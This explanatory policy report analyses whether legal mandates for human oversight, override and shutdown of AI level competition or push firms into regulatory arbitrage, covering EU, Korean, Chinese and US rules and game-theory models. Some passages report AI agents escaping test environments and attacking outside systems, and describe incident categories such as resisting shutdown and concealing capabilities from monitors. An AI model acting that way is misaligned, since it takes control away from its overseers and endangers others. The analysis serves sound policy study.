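# Do Legal Requirements for Human Oversight of AI Level Competition or Drive Regulatory Arbitrage?

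## What is an oversight mandate, and what would count as avoiding one?

The European Union's AI Act, like several other laws and bills, requires that people be able to supervise certain AI systems, override their outputs or shut them down. These features may make systems more expensive or slower. A rule that binds every competitor could remove that disadvantage, but it could also push business towards countries or kinds of product that it does not cover.

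Two companies might sell similar AI agents, programs that carry out a task in many steps, running commands and changing files as they go. One company's agent waits for a person's approval before each important step, and the user can stop it at any time. The rival's agent has neither safeguard and finishes sooner. A customer who has a deadline and has rarely seen an agent do real damage will probably buy the faster one. The cautious company can then either accept the lost sale or remove the pauses.

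Something close to this comparison exists inside a single product. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, originally asked for approval of every file write and every command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, this meant users could not start a large task and walk away. In August 2026 Anthropic replaced that default on its individual and team plans with an automated check of each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that business customers who use the new mode submit about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to shared code), and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission prompts bypassed. The productivity figure comes from the vendor, and the people who chose the mode may already have been heavier users. It is decent evidence that prompts slow people down, but not of how much.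 The bypassed sessions are harder to dismiss, since those customers had supervision available and turned it off.

If a law requires both companies to build in the pause and the stop, the customer can no longer get a faster agent by switching between them, and the companies compete to provide supervision at the lowest cost. The pause still delays the work as much as before, so some customers will go back to doing the job by hand, and others will look for another seller that the law does not cover.

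A correctable AI system is one whose operators can supervise it, override its outputs, change it and shut it down. Researchers use the word "corrigible", often for something more demanding. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) describes a system that stays amenable to correction, shutdown or modification. The original 2015 formulation by Nate Soares and colleagues, which *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) recounts, also covers honesty towards the programmers and a tendency to repair safety measures that break. Researchers worry that a system might resist correction. An agent could have a working stop button and still not be corrigible if training had left it with a tendency to keep people from pressing the button.

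An oversight mandate is a legal duty to build in or carry out human supervision, override or shutdown. The oversight cost is whatever a company loses by meeting that duty, in money, speed, performance or customers. Published figures rarely isolate it. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, cite estimates that compliance with the AI Act could cost up to €400,000 for some systems and add up to 17% to development costs, but those figures cover all of the Act's duties and leave out lost sales. The oversight cost can also change with the technology. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, notes that earlier work had not specified AI goals that were both corrigible and competitive with the alternatives, and proposes a method for making nearly any goal corrigible without loss of performance. Hudson tested the method in toy grid environments and with prompts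 to language models, which are very different settings from a commercial agent's. Even if the method scales, companies would still have to pay any human reviewers the mandate requires.

### Stopping, overriding and reviewing

Laws and commentators use "human oversight" for duties that differ widely in cost. The cheapest is usually the ability to stop a system, which a company provides by building a kill switch, a mechanism that halts the system at once. Most of the expense is in engineering and testing, and the switch adds almost nothing to the cost of a task in which nobody uses it. The engineering isn't trivial for agents. *AgentStripes* (2026), a maturity model for rating them, adds the condition that halting must actually stop the ongoing work.

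The ability to override a decision requires more. Someone has to see the decision, understand it and act before it takes effect, so the company may need a waiting period as well as a control panel. Sometimes no useful waiting period exists. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, give the example of a self-driving car whose passenger can override the choice of route but not emergency braking, which is over before a person could react. A person can only adjust the brake's sensitivity beforehand.

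A duty to have a person review each decision costs money every time the system acts. If an agent takes 200 actions in a task and each review lasts 15 seconds, the reviewer spends 50 minutes per task, so twice as many tasks cost twice as much to review.

Baum and Laux call the reviewer a gate, because nothing happens without that person's contribution, and call someone who can stop or override the system a switch, because it runs unless that person steps in. The two roles can vary separately in practice. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which documented 30 commercial agents, recorded approval requirements and emergency stops as separate features. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points to usage data from Anthropic suggesting that experienced users act less often as gates, because they approve more actions automatically,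 but more often as switches, because they interrupt their agents more.

The most expensive oversight duty is not necessarily the most protective. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one permission prompt showed a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Refusals fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic sells the automated alternative, and the testers worked in a mock environment with nothing of their own at risk, so the exact rates are somewhat suspect.

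Others have found effects in the same direction. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review under time pressure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) counted 80 cases among 290 reports in which users had let an agent act without approval, in some cases because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that too many requests use up the time saved by delegating and make the reviews worse.

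Review seems to work better on fewer, larger questions. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. A rejected plan may only mean that the user wanted something else, but it suggests that the user read it.

Baum and Laux hold that an overseer must be prepared for the job and able to monitor the system and intervene, so as to reduce its risks substantially. A person who approves everything without judgment does not qualify. Mandates can impose different duties, so evidence about one duty does not carry over to another. A company that leaves a market because the law requires human review of every action might have accepted a requirement for a stop button.

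### Levelling the field and slipping off it

In trade policy, a level playing field means common rules that prevent businesses in one country from undercutting rivals in another, according to the Institute for Government's *UK–EU future relationship*. Trade Knowledge Exchange's *The elusive notion of “a level playing field”* calls the phrase one of the vaguest in trade. For oversight, a narrower meaning is enough, namely a market in which every rival has the same duty, so that none gains by dropping it. The AI Act's recitals state this aim for AI providers inside and outside the EU, as Yew and colleagues note. The same duty can still burden rivals unequally, because a kill switch that costs a fixed sum to build takes a larger share of a start-up's budget than of a large company's.

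Regulatory arbitrage means arranging a business so that a stricter rule no longer applies, while continuing the activity the rule was meant to govern. Partnoy (2019), in *The Law of Two Prices*, locates it in the gap between a transaction's economic substance and its legal treatment, where the treatment changes but the substance does not. Pollman (2019), in *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits*, distinguishes arbitrage between jurisdictions from arbitrage between legal categories. Plainer names for these are relocation and reclassification.

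Relocation means moving development, testing or deployment to a laxer jurisdiction. The music-sharing service Kazaa relocated outright after litigation in the Netherlands, when its founders sold the application to a company incorporated in Vanuatu, which had no copyright law. Relocation can also happen largely on paper. Before the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect, Facebook rewrote its terms so that its American headquarters, instead of its Irish office, handled the data of 1.5 billion users. Pollman reports both cases.

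Reclassification means changing a product's legal category without moving the business. Yew and colleagues write that Chrysler designed a small vehicle for 2001 to qualify as a light truck, a category with less burdensome environmental requirements than passenger cars. They also describe how, after the EU regulated genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to breed unregulated plants with similar qualities. An AI company might similarly add a nominal human reviewer and describe its product as merely advisory.

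Withdrawal from a market differs from both. A company that stops selling its agent in a country hasn't found a way around the rule, because it gives up the activity there, along with the revenue. The law then keeps that company's unsupervised agents away from the people it covers, but it also leaves those people without any agent from that company. That loss can be large, and anyone assessing a mandate should count it.

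Leaving a market is harder to distinguish from arbitrage when a company formally withdraws but keeps its customers. Yew and colleagues describe a company that runs its AI system outside the EU and delivers the outputs to a person who is also outside the EU, but whose decisions affect people inside it. The company could argue that only a human decision entered the EU. This would be arbitrage, because the company's activity and income both continue.

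### Where the rule attaches

Whether moving helps a company depends on what triggers the duty. A location-based rule applies to whoever develops or operates within a territory. For example, a call centre can escape a state's minimum wage by moving across the state line, and still serve the same callers. A market-access rule applies to whoever sells into or operates in a market, wherever the company has its headquarters. A toymaker can't avoid a country's toy safety standards by moving its factory abroad, because the standards apply to all toys sold in that country.

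A company can avoid a rule on where it may test or train an AI system by moving that work elsewhere. Moving doesn't avoid a rule on selling the system, which leaves the company to comply, withdraw from the market or try to have the system reclassified. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a study of whether EU rules would shape products worldwide, lists the size of the market, a company's ability to leave it and the cost of making different versions among the relevant factors.

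Companies sometimes contest which type of rule they face. When plaintiffs sued Google under Illinois's biometric privacy law, Google argued that the law did not apply because the conduct occurred on remote servers. According to Yew and colleagues, the court refused to dismiss the case and noted that Illinois residents had taken the photographs and uploaded them from an Illinois internet address.

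### What would count as evidence

If a rule causes relocation, some of the regulated activity should reappear outside the rule's reach. The share that does is called leakage. Suppose a territory has 100 test sites before a rule and 70 afterwards, and 15 of the missing 30 reopen across the border. Leakage is then 15% of the original total but half of the decline, so it matters which denominator a study uses. The other 15 sites closed without reopening elsewhere, so they don't count as leakage.

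It is hard to know what companies would have done anyway. *Regulatory Migration to Europe* (2026) shows one way to study this, using initial coin offerings, in which ventures raise money by selling new digital tokens. American securities regulators signalled tougher enforcement in July 2017, and no Europe-wide rule change happened at the same time. A sudden shift in European offerings around that date would therefore suggest that the American action caused it, though other explanations remain possible. Token sales are close to a best case for relocation because they are open to buyers anywhere and cheap to move. A company with test vehicles on the road or staff in an office would find it harder to relocate.

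Firms can reclassify a product without moving to another jurisdiction, and in those cases the sign to look for is a rise in the unregulated version's market share. If products that do the same work as before start to appear under a more lightly regulated category soon after a rule takes effect, arbitrage is the likely reason. Buyers may simply prefer the new version, so it helps to check whether the same shift occurred where no such rule applied.

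Levelling needs its own evidence, since companies may also stay put when the duty costs them almost nothing or nobody enforces it. The test is whether the cost gap between covered rivals closes. In the two-agent example, the supervised agent should stop losing customers to its rival once both have to pause, and the difference in speed should shrink because the rival has slowed down. If it shrinks because the cautious company quietly dropped its pauses, the rule has failed. A rule can also level competition among the companies it covers while some business moves outside its reach, so a study that looks for only one effect may miss the other.

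A company's threat to leave is much weaker evidence than any of this. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which disputes the belief that safety oversight slows AI development prohibitively, cites a warning from OpenAI that regulatory arbitrage will drive development to jurisdictions with minimal oversight. OpenAI may be right, but a company in its position has reason to issue the warning whether or not it would move, because the threat is easy to make and a legislature that believes it may soften the rule.

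Leaving also has drawbacks that a company threatening to go may not mention. Pollman asks why arbitrage isn't more common, given how many differences between laws there are to exploit, and answers partly that a company leaving one law behind also leaves the place's other laws, along with the skilled workers, investors and reputation it has there. Some businesses do leave, as Kazaa's sale to a Vanuatu company shows. But companies that threaten to leave seldom specify what they would move, and under a market-access rule, a company that moved its headquarters abroad would still be bound by the duty unless it also gave up its customers in that market.

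## Which laws require AI systems to be overseen, overridden or shut down?

Few AI oversight requirements were in force by December 2026, though South Korea and China had some. The EU had enacted the most detailed requirement but postponed its start by more than a year. In the United States, requirements for AI kill switches appeared only in bills before Congress and in recommendations to the California legislature.

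| Instrument | Duty | Who bears it | Reach | Enforcement | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Build in monitoring, override and a stop; assign trained overseers | Providers and professional users of high-risk systems | Market-access for providers; partly location-based for users | Fines up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | Law; duties start 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 |
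| South Korea, AI Basic Act, Article 34 | Human management and supervision | Businesses providing high-impact AI | Market-access | Correction or suspension orders; up to 30 million won for ignoring one | In force since 22 January 2026 |
| China, generative AI measures | Stop illegal output, correct the model, report | Providers of services to the public | Market-access | Suspension of service; penalties under other laws | In force since 15 August 2023 |
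| AI Kill Switch Act (US) | Keep the ability to cut off users and shut down; obey federal orders | Large companies with costly models | No place-of-business test; in effect market-access | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an order | Bill |
| AI Emergency Button Act (US) | Install a kill switch | Sellers of advanced models in the US | Market-access | The company, not the government, activates the switch | Bill; fast-track attempt failed |
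| California report | Demonstrate shutdown; obey emergency state orders | Large AI developers | Open | State orders, subject to court review | Recommendations only |
| White House Accord (US) | Internal controls, outside auditor, board committee | Six signatory companies | Signatories only | None | Voluntary |

### The European Union

The AI Act attaches its oversight duty to high-risk systems. Some are high-risk because of their use, for example in hiring, credit scoring, school admissions or policing. Others are part of products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices and lifts. The provider, meaning the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build the oversight measures in or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system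 in its work. Under Article 14(4), the system must enable the people assigned to oversee it, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

- (a) understand its capacities and limits well enough to monitor it, and to detect and deal with anomalies and unexpected performance;
- (b) remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output, especially when the system gives recommendations for people to act on;
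- (c) interpret the output correctly, with the help of whatever interpretation tools are available;
- (d) decide in a particular situation not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The last two items are the override and the stop. The words "safe state" make the stop harder to build, because cutting the power to a surgical robot during an operation could injure the patient. The first three items concern what the overseer knows, and a provider can satisfy them at least partly with training material and a good interface. A warning about automation bias might meet item (b), but it's doubtful that it would change much, given how rarely Anthropic's paid testers refused a plainly dangerous command.

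None of the five items requires a person to approve each decision. Article 14(5) of the Act comes closest. When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as their face, two competent people must separately confirm the match before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Otherwise the Act mostly requires that someone be able to step in, which is cheaper than having someone approve each decision.

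Article 26 requires the deployer of a high-risk system to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system, and if it has reason to think that using it as instructed presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. It must keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell workers before using a high-risk system on them. An employer choosing between two high-risk hiring tools will need an overseer for either, so neither seller gains by leaving oversight out. The employer could still avoid the expense of an overseer by choosing a tool outside the high-risk category.

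Under Article 2, the duties apply to any provider that puts a system on the EU market, wherever it has its headquarters, and to foreign providers and deployers when someone uses the system's output in the EU. A Texan company that sells CV-ranking software to an employer in Lyon has to comply. So does a Texan recruiter who runs the software in Texas and sends the employer a shortlist. But the Act doesn't require a company that builds a system in Berlin and sells it only in Brazil to give its Brazilian customers a stop button, provided nobody uses the output in the EU.

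Deployers are treated differently, because their duties depend on location. The Act binds any organisation in the EU that uses a high-risk system in its work. If a German company's head office uses such a system to screen applicants for jobs in India, it has to assign a trained overseer. If the Indian subsidiary runs the same software and nobody in the EU uses the results, the subsidiary probably doesn't have to. The deployer rules also carry the recurring cost of staff.

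These duties have not started. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July moved them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027, but the technical standards that companies need for compliance ran late. Under Article 111, most systems already on the market when the duties begin come under the rules only if their design changes significantly. This gives providers some reason to launch early and then avoid significant design changes.

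### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act covers "high-impact" AI in fields that overlap heavily with the EU's list, including energy, healthcare, hiring, loan screening and transport. Article 34 requires a business that provides such a system, or a product built on one, to arrange for people to manage and supervise it. The Act has no equivalent of the EU's five items and leaves the detail to the government. Its territorial reach is similar to the EU law's. Article 4 extends the Act to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea, and large foreign providers without a Korean office must appoint a local representative.

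The penalty is far smaller than the EU's. If a business neglects supervision, the Ministry of Science and ICT can order it to correct or suspend the violation, and only a business that ignores the order risks a fine of up to 30 million won, about $20,000. The ministry has also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The maximum fine is roughly a junior employee's annual pay, so it would hardly persuade a reluctant company to hire a reviewer, though an order to suspend the service might.

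China's binding duties mainly control content. Under Article 14 of the 2023 interim measures on generative AI, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the model and report to the authorities. One article of the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms requires platforms both to establish mechanisms for manual intervention and to promote material in line with "mainstream" values on home pages and trending lists. The human override there is therefore a tool of state content policy, though platforms still have to pay for the staff.

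A newer set of Chinese rules covers services that imitate human companions. The December 2025 draft would have required a person to take over the conversation when a user said they intended to commit suicide. The final rules took effect on 15 July 2026, according to the South China Morning Post's *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (2026). China's closest equivalent to a general right to stop an AI system is in a set of non-binding ethical norms from 2021, under which people may halt a system at any time.

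The generative AI measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, not to development or use that doesn't involve such a service. If a foreign service breaks them, the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, can have other agencies take technical measures against it, which in practice can mean blocking it. That power lets the regulator enforce a market-access rule without collecting a fine from a company abroad.

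### Bills in Congress

The more detailed federal proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced on 23 July. It would give the secretary of homeland security 90 days to issue rules requiring companies to keep the ability to stop a model from running, end users' access to it, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes a capability to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down", but the bill only obliges the secretary to consider requiring throttling, along with other milder measures such as disabling a single capability or falling back to an earlier version.

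The secretary could order a company to use these controls after a "covered incident". An incident is covered if a system's unintended conduct kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. The other kinds of covered incident need not involve harm. They include interference with a lawful instruction to shut down, a system's concealment of its capabilities or actions from a monitoring mechanism, and a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. The company must report an incident within 15 days of learning of it.

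An order would take effect without waiting for an appeal. The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the request would fail if it went unanswered for five days. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, while other violations could cost up to $2 million. For a company that earns $500 million a year from its AI, 25 days of defiance could use up a year's revenue. A company that earns $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day, so it might consider whether defiance is worth the penalty.

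That $500 million is also one of the bill's thresholds. The bill covers companies that offer an AI system to third parties through a hosted service or similar channel and that, together with their affiliates, earned at least that much from it in the previous year. The computing power used to develop the system must also have cost more than $100 million at market prices. Counting affiliates prevents a company from avoiding the duty by splitting itself up. The thresholds spare start-ups the fixed cost of a kill switch, but they also exempt a rival earning $400 million. Building the switch probably wouldn't put the larger company at much of a disadvantage. Customers who depend on uninterrupted service might worry more about a government order to shut it down.

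The bill does not require a company to have a place of business in the United States to be covered, and it would let the secretary investigate abroad where applicable law permits. American courts generally presume that a statute applies only within the country unless Congress indicates otherwise, so the bill probably would not cover a foreign company with no American customers, which in effect makes it a condition of access to the American market.

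Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed a simpler bill, the AI Emergency Button Act. It would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States and let the company decide whether to use it. According to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Kennedy tried on 16 September to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which a single objection defeats. Rand Paul objected, asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. He proposed a committee to study the risks first, which Kennedy rejected as a delay. Paul's question about which models count as "advanced" is fair. Because one objection was enough to block the bill, its failure doesn't show how a majority would have voted.

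That same day, Everett and Gold (2026) judged in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that Congress had essentially lost its chance to act before the November elections. Any bills that have not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

The White House has a voluntary arrangement instead. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed an accord on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) describes the accord as self-policing. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. A signatory that spends money on controls has no assurance that the other five, or companies that never signed, will do the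 same.

### California

California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 is a disclosure law for the largest AI developers. They must publish how they assess catastrophic risk and must report critical safety incidents, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have required a kill switch.

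Newsom returned to the idea on 18 September 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had left their testing environments and attacked outside systems. His executive order told state agencies to recommend changes to the law within two months, but did not itself require a kill switch. One item for them to consider, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026), was a kill switch whose effectiveness an independent organisation would verify on an ongoing basis. Without that verification, a company could meet the requirement with a switch that had never been shown to work.

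The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated 16 November. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the state would set baseline standards and independent organisations would test models during training, development and deployment. Companies would need verified protocols for containing and shutting down their models. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the state would license the auditors and might assign them to companies rather than let companies choose their own. Developers would have 48 hours to report a critical incident, down from 15 days.

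State officials could order an immediate halt if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays an Anadolu Agency report. The developer would have to comply at once but could ask a court to suspend the order. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and withdraw the order once the danger had passed. CalMatters describes the power as being for cases where companies refuse to act themselves, which makes it more of a last resort.

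The report isn't law, and the state has no such power until the legislature grants it. Legislators could begin proposing bills on 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and "real shutdown authority". Legislators will have to decide whether the duty covers models trained in California or models that Californians use. The choice is especially important for the cap on recursive self-improvement, because that work happens inside a laboratory and may never involve a customer in the state.

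Proposals for kill switches also differ on who may use them and when. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) calls these questions dangerously unclear. Kennedy would leave the decision to the company, Lieu and Moran would let a federal official act after an incident, and the California panel would let state officials act before one. A company's risk from a mistaken shutdown, and so part of its oversight cost, depends heavily on which version passes.

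### What the texts leave uncovered

These rules mostly wouldn't apply to the two competing agents described earlier, one that pauses for approval and one that doesn't, if they did ordinary programming. Programming isn't one of the EU's high-risk uses. The AI Act has separate duties for general-purpose models, and the European Commission can order a provider to restrict or withdraw one, but those duties don't include Article 14's override or stop button. The AI Kill Switch Act would cover the agents only above its thresholds, and it would require a way to shut them down but not a pause before important steps. A company that dropped its approval prompts to win customers would generally break none of the laws or bills in the table.

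Systems that companies use only in-house are another large gap. The AI Act excludes research and testing before a system reaches the market, unless the testing is in real-world conditions. The AI Kill Switch Act covers only technology that a company makes available to third parties, and its definition of an incident excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Yet the attacks that prompted Newsom's order began in tests. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so a lawyer could argue that an escaped agent is no longer part of it, but "other structured testing" has no such condition. The California report would cover training and development, and Newsom had asked for a definition of safety incidents that includes loss of control.

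Military systems are outside the EU and Korean acts altogether when defence or national security is their only purpose.

Once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) for anyone to download, it can't switch off copies on other people's computers. The AI Kill Switch Act would apply to companies that operate a system and offer it through a hosted service or similar mechanism. It would probably not cover a developer that only publishes weights, though it could cover a large company that hosts the same model. The bill requires the secretary to consider how developers release weights when updating its definitions, so its coverage could change.

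The bill's cost threshold could also weaken without anyone evading it. The threshold is based on what the computing power would cost at prevailing cloud prices, so a model that costs $120 million to train today would fall below it if those prices dropped by a quarter. The secretary would have to update the definitions every year and could lower the figure. Until the figure was lowered, a company could train an equally capable model without having to include a kill switch.

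## When does a common rule remove the cost disadvantage, in theory?

Supervised products stop being at a disadvantage when the rule covers every company competing for the same customers and any company that breaks it loses more than it gains. The table shows why the penalty matters, using invented annual profits, in millions of dollars, for two companies that sell competing AI agents. Company A's profit comes first in each cell.

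| | B keeps oversight | B drops oversight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A keeps oversight** | 10, 10 | 4, 13 |
| **A drops oversight** | 13, 4 | 6, 6 |

If B keeps its oversight, A can earn 13 instead of 10 by dropping its own. If B drops its oversight, A earns 6 by doing the same and only 4 by keeping its own. So whatever B does, A earns more by dropping oversight, and the same is true for B. They end up with 6 each, although each would have earned 10 if both had kept their oversight. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise between the two companies wouldn't solve it, because either could still gain by breaking the promise.

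If a company that drops oversight is certain to face a penalty of 4, both companies comply. When B complies, A would earn 9 by dropping oversight and 10 by complying. When B drops oversight, A would earn 2 by dropping it too and 4 by complying. The same holds for B, so nobody pays the penalty, and each company earns 4 more than it did without the law. A penalty of 2.5 would be too small, because a company would still earn 10.5 by dropping oversight while its rival complied. One company would then probably comply and lose customers to the other. The penalty has to exceed the largest gain from dropping oversight, which here is 3.

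Regulators don't catch every violator, and if they catch one in four, a penalty of 4 costs a violator 1 on average, so both companies go back to dropping oversight. A penalty deters them only if p × F > g, where p is the chance of detection, F is the penalty and g is the gain from dropping oversight. Here g is 3, so with a one-in-four chance of detection, F has to exceed 12. Mistaken fines weaken the deterrent further, because a company that might be fined anyway has less reason to comply. If regulators fine 25% of violators and 5% of compliant companies, dropping oversight adds only 20 percentage points to the risk of a fine, and F has to exceed 15.

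If the chance of detection is one in ten, the EU AI Act's maximum fine for a large company, 3% of worldwide turnover, becomes an expected fine of 0.3%, and some companies might save more than that by ignoring the oversight duty. But companies that are caught can also lose customers. In the model in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), buyers refuse the product of a team that they find has skipped precautions, and the team earns nothing. That would deter more than most fines do, but only if customers care about the precautions, which is doubtful for people who turn off the approval prompts themselves.

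The table also assumes that both companies suffer when both drop oversight, through accidents, lawsuits or lost trust. If third parties bear all the harm, the companies may earn more when both drop oversight, and both would then have reason to oppose the law. A large enough penalty would still level competition between them.

People don't always respond to risk as the arithmetic predicts. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants frequently chose the faster, unsafe option even in the treatment with the highest private risk. Those who were behind chose it more often than those who were ahead, and once both players had chosen it, they tended to keep choosing it. Players in an experimental game may not behave like company boards, but the result suggests that a penalty large enough to restrain a market leader might not restrain a company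 that is behind.

### One company under two kinds of rule

The payoff table leaves out geography. Suppose a company sells 100 units of its AI agent a year, 60 in a market that has just adopted an oversight mandate and 40 elsewhere. Its margin is 20 per unit before oversight, which costs 3 per unit. Moving the business abroad would cost 200.

Under a location-based rule, the duty covers all 100 units as long as the company stays. Moving saves 300 and costs 200, so the company moves and still sells to the same 60 customers.

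Under a market-access rule, moving saves the company nothing, because the duty applies to those 60 units wherever it is based. To get outside the rule's reach, it would have to stop selling in that market and forfeit 60 × 17 = 1,020, so it complies.

The company may still sell an unsupervised version to the other 40 customers, which would save 40 × 3 = 120. It will do so if creating and maintaining a second version costs 90, but if that costs 150, it will sell the supervised agent to everyone.

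The same conditions hold for any company. Let Q be total sales, R sales in the regulated market, m the margin per unit before oversight costs, c the oversight cost per unit, M the cost of moving and V the cost of a second version, all measured over the same period.

| Decision | Worthwhile if | In the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Move, under a location-based rule | c × Q > M | 300 > 200: it moves |
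| Leave the market, under a market-access rule | (m − c) × R < 0 | 1,020 is above 0: it stays |
| Make an unsupervised version for other markets | c × (Q − R) > V | 120 > 90: yes; 120 < 150: no |

Under the location-based rule, the company moves once oversight costs more than 2 a unit, whereas under the market-access rule it stays until oversight uses up its whole margin of 20. The location-based rule compares even less favourably if moving is a one-off expense, because annual savings of 300 would repay the cost of the move in eight months.

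A location-based rule also fails to level competition in the home market, because a foreign rival can sell to the same 60 customers without paying the 3 that a company that stays must pay. Under a market-access rule, both sellers bear the cost, and they may be able to pass part of it on in higher prices. The example simplifies by holding margins and sales fixed, since some customers would go without an agent if it became slower or more expensive.

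A company that can't profitably leave may still avoid the duty by reclassifying its product or secretly ignoring the rule. Reclassifying would save at least 60 × 3 = 180, so it is worthwhile if the redesign and the lawyers cost less than that. Secretly ignoring the rule also saves 180, so with a one-in-four chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed 720 to deter this. A market-access rule therefore needs well-drawn categories and credible enforcement. Yew and colleagues point out that the AI Act obliges providers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it, which should at least give regulators someone to pursue, but they argue that opportunities for arbitrage remain.

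### The Brussels effect and third markets

When a second version costs 150, the company supervises all 100 units even though the law covers only 60. This is the "Brussels effect", in which foreign sellers adopt one large market's rule everywhere because separate versions would cost more. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold cite Apple, which switched to USB-C chargers worldwide after the EU mandated them.

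The effect occurs only if the regulated market is too profitable to leave and a second version would cost more than it saves. Both conditions depend on market size. If the regulated market bought only 40 units and the rest of the world bought 60, an unsupervised version would save 180 instead of 120, so the company would spend the 150 needed to make it.

Some oversight duties are probably more likely than others to spread beyond the places that require them. Once a company has built a stop button, removing it for some customers saves almost nothing, so the company will tend to leave it in. With human review, a company may be able to create a second version by doing little more than not hiring reviewers for customers elsewhere. It could similarly use a software setting to switch off approval pauses by country. The Brussels effect is therefore more plausible for cheap duties than for those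 that slow a product down most.

A company that supplies one version everywhere can still be at a disadvantage in third markets, where no such duty applies. A local rival there doesn't pay the 3 a unit and may have a faster product. Suppose it takes 10 of the company's 40 customers. The company then earns 30 × 17 = 510 in those markets. An unsupervised version could have kept all 40 customers and earned 40 × 20 = 800, which is 290 more, so the second version is worth making even at a cost of 150. Competition abroad can therefore undo the Brussels effect, and companies that keep the single version have a reason to want other countries to adopt the same rule.

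Governments also react to what companies do. In the sequence Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe, a government regulates, companies comply or evade, and the government then either tolerates the evasion or steps up enforcement, for example by extending its law to conduct abroad. If it steps up enforcement, companies may withdraw from the market. A company that expects the government to tolerate evasion has little reason to comply. If only some companies evade, the law puts those that comply at a cost disadvantage, because they compete in the same market against products that don't meet the standard.

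The journal article behind that account, *AI regulation* (Lancieri, 2025), describes a trade-off between arbitrage and fragmentation. Companies can exploit differences between governments' laws if governments tolerate them, but if each government closes off its own market, companies have to build separate products and lose economies of scale. Groups of like-minded countries might harmonise their rules, but Lancieri and colleagues expect fragmentation to prevail and think a Brussels effect for AI is unlikely in the short to medium term. Their forecast is based on geopolitics and does not follow from the logic of the game.

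### Races for a prize

AI developers may be competing for more than this year's sales. If the first to reach a certain capability wins most of the market, a small delay could cost a developer far more than 3 a unit.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. "Enmity", e, measures how much a team minds a rival's success, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

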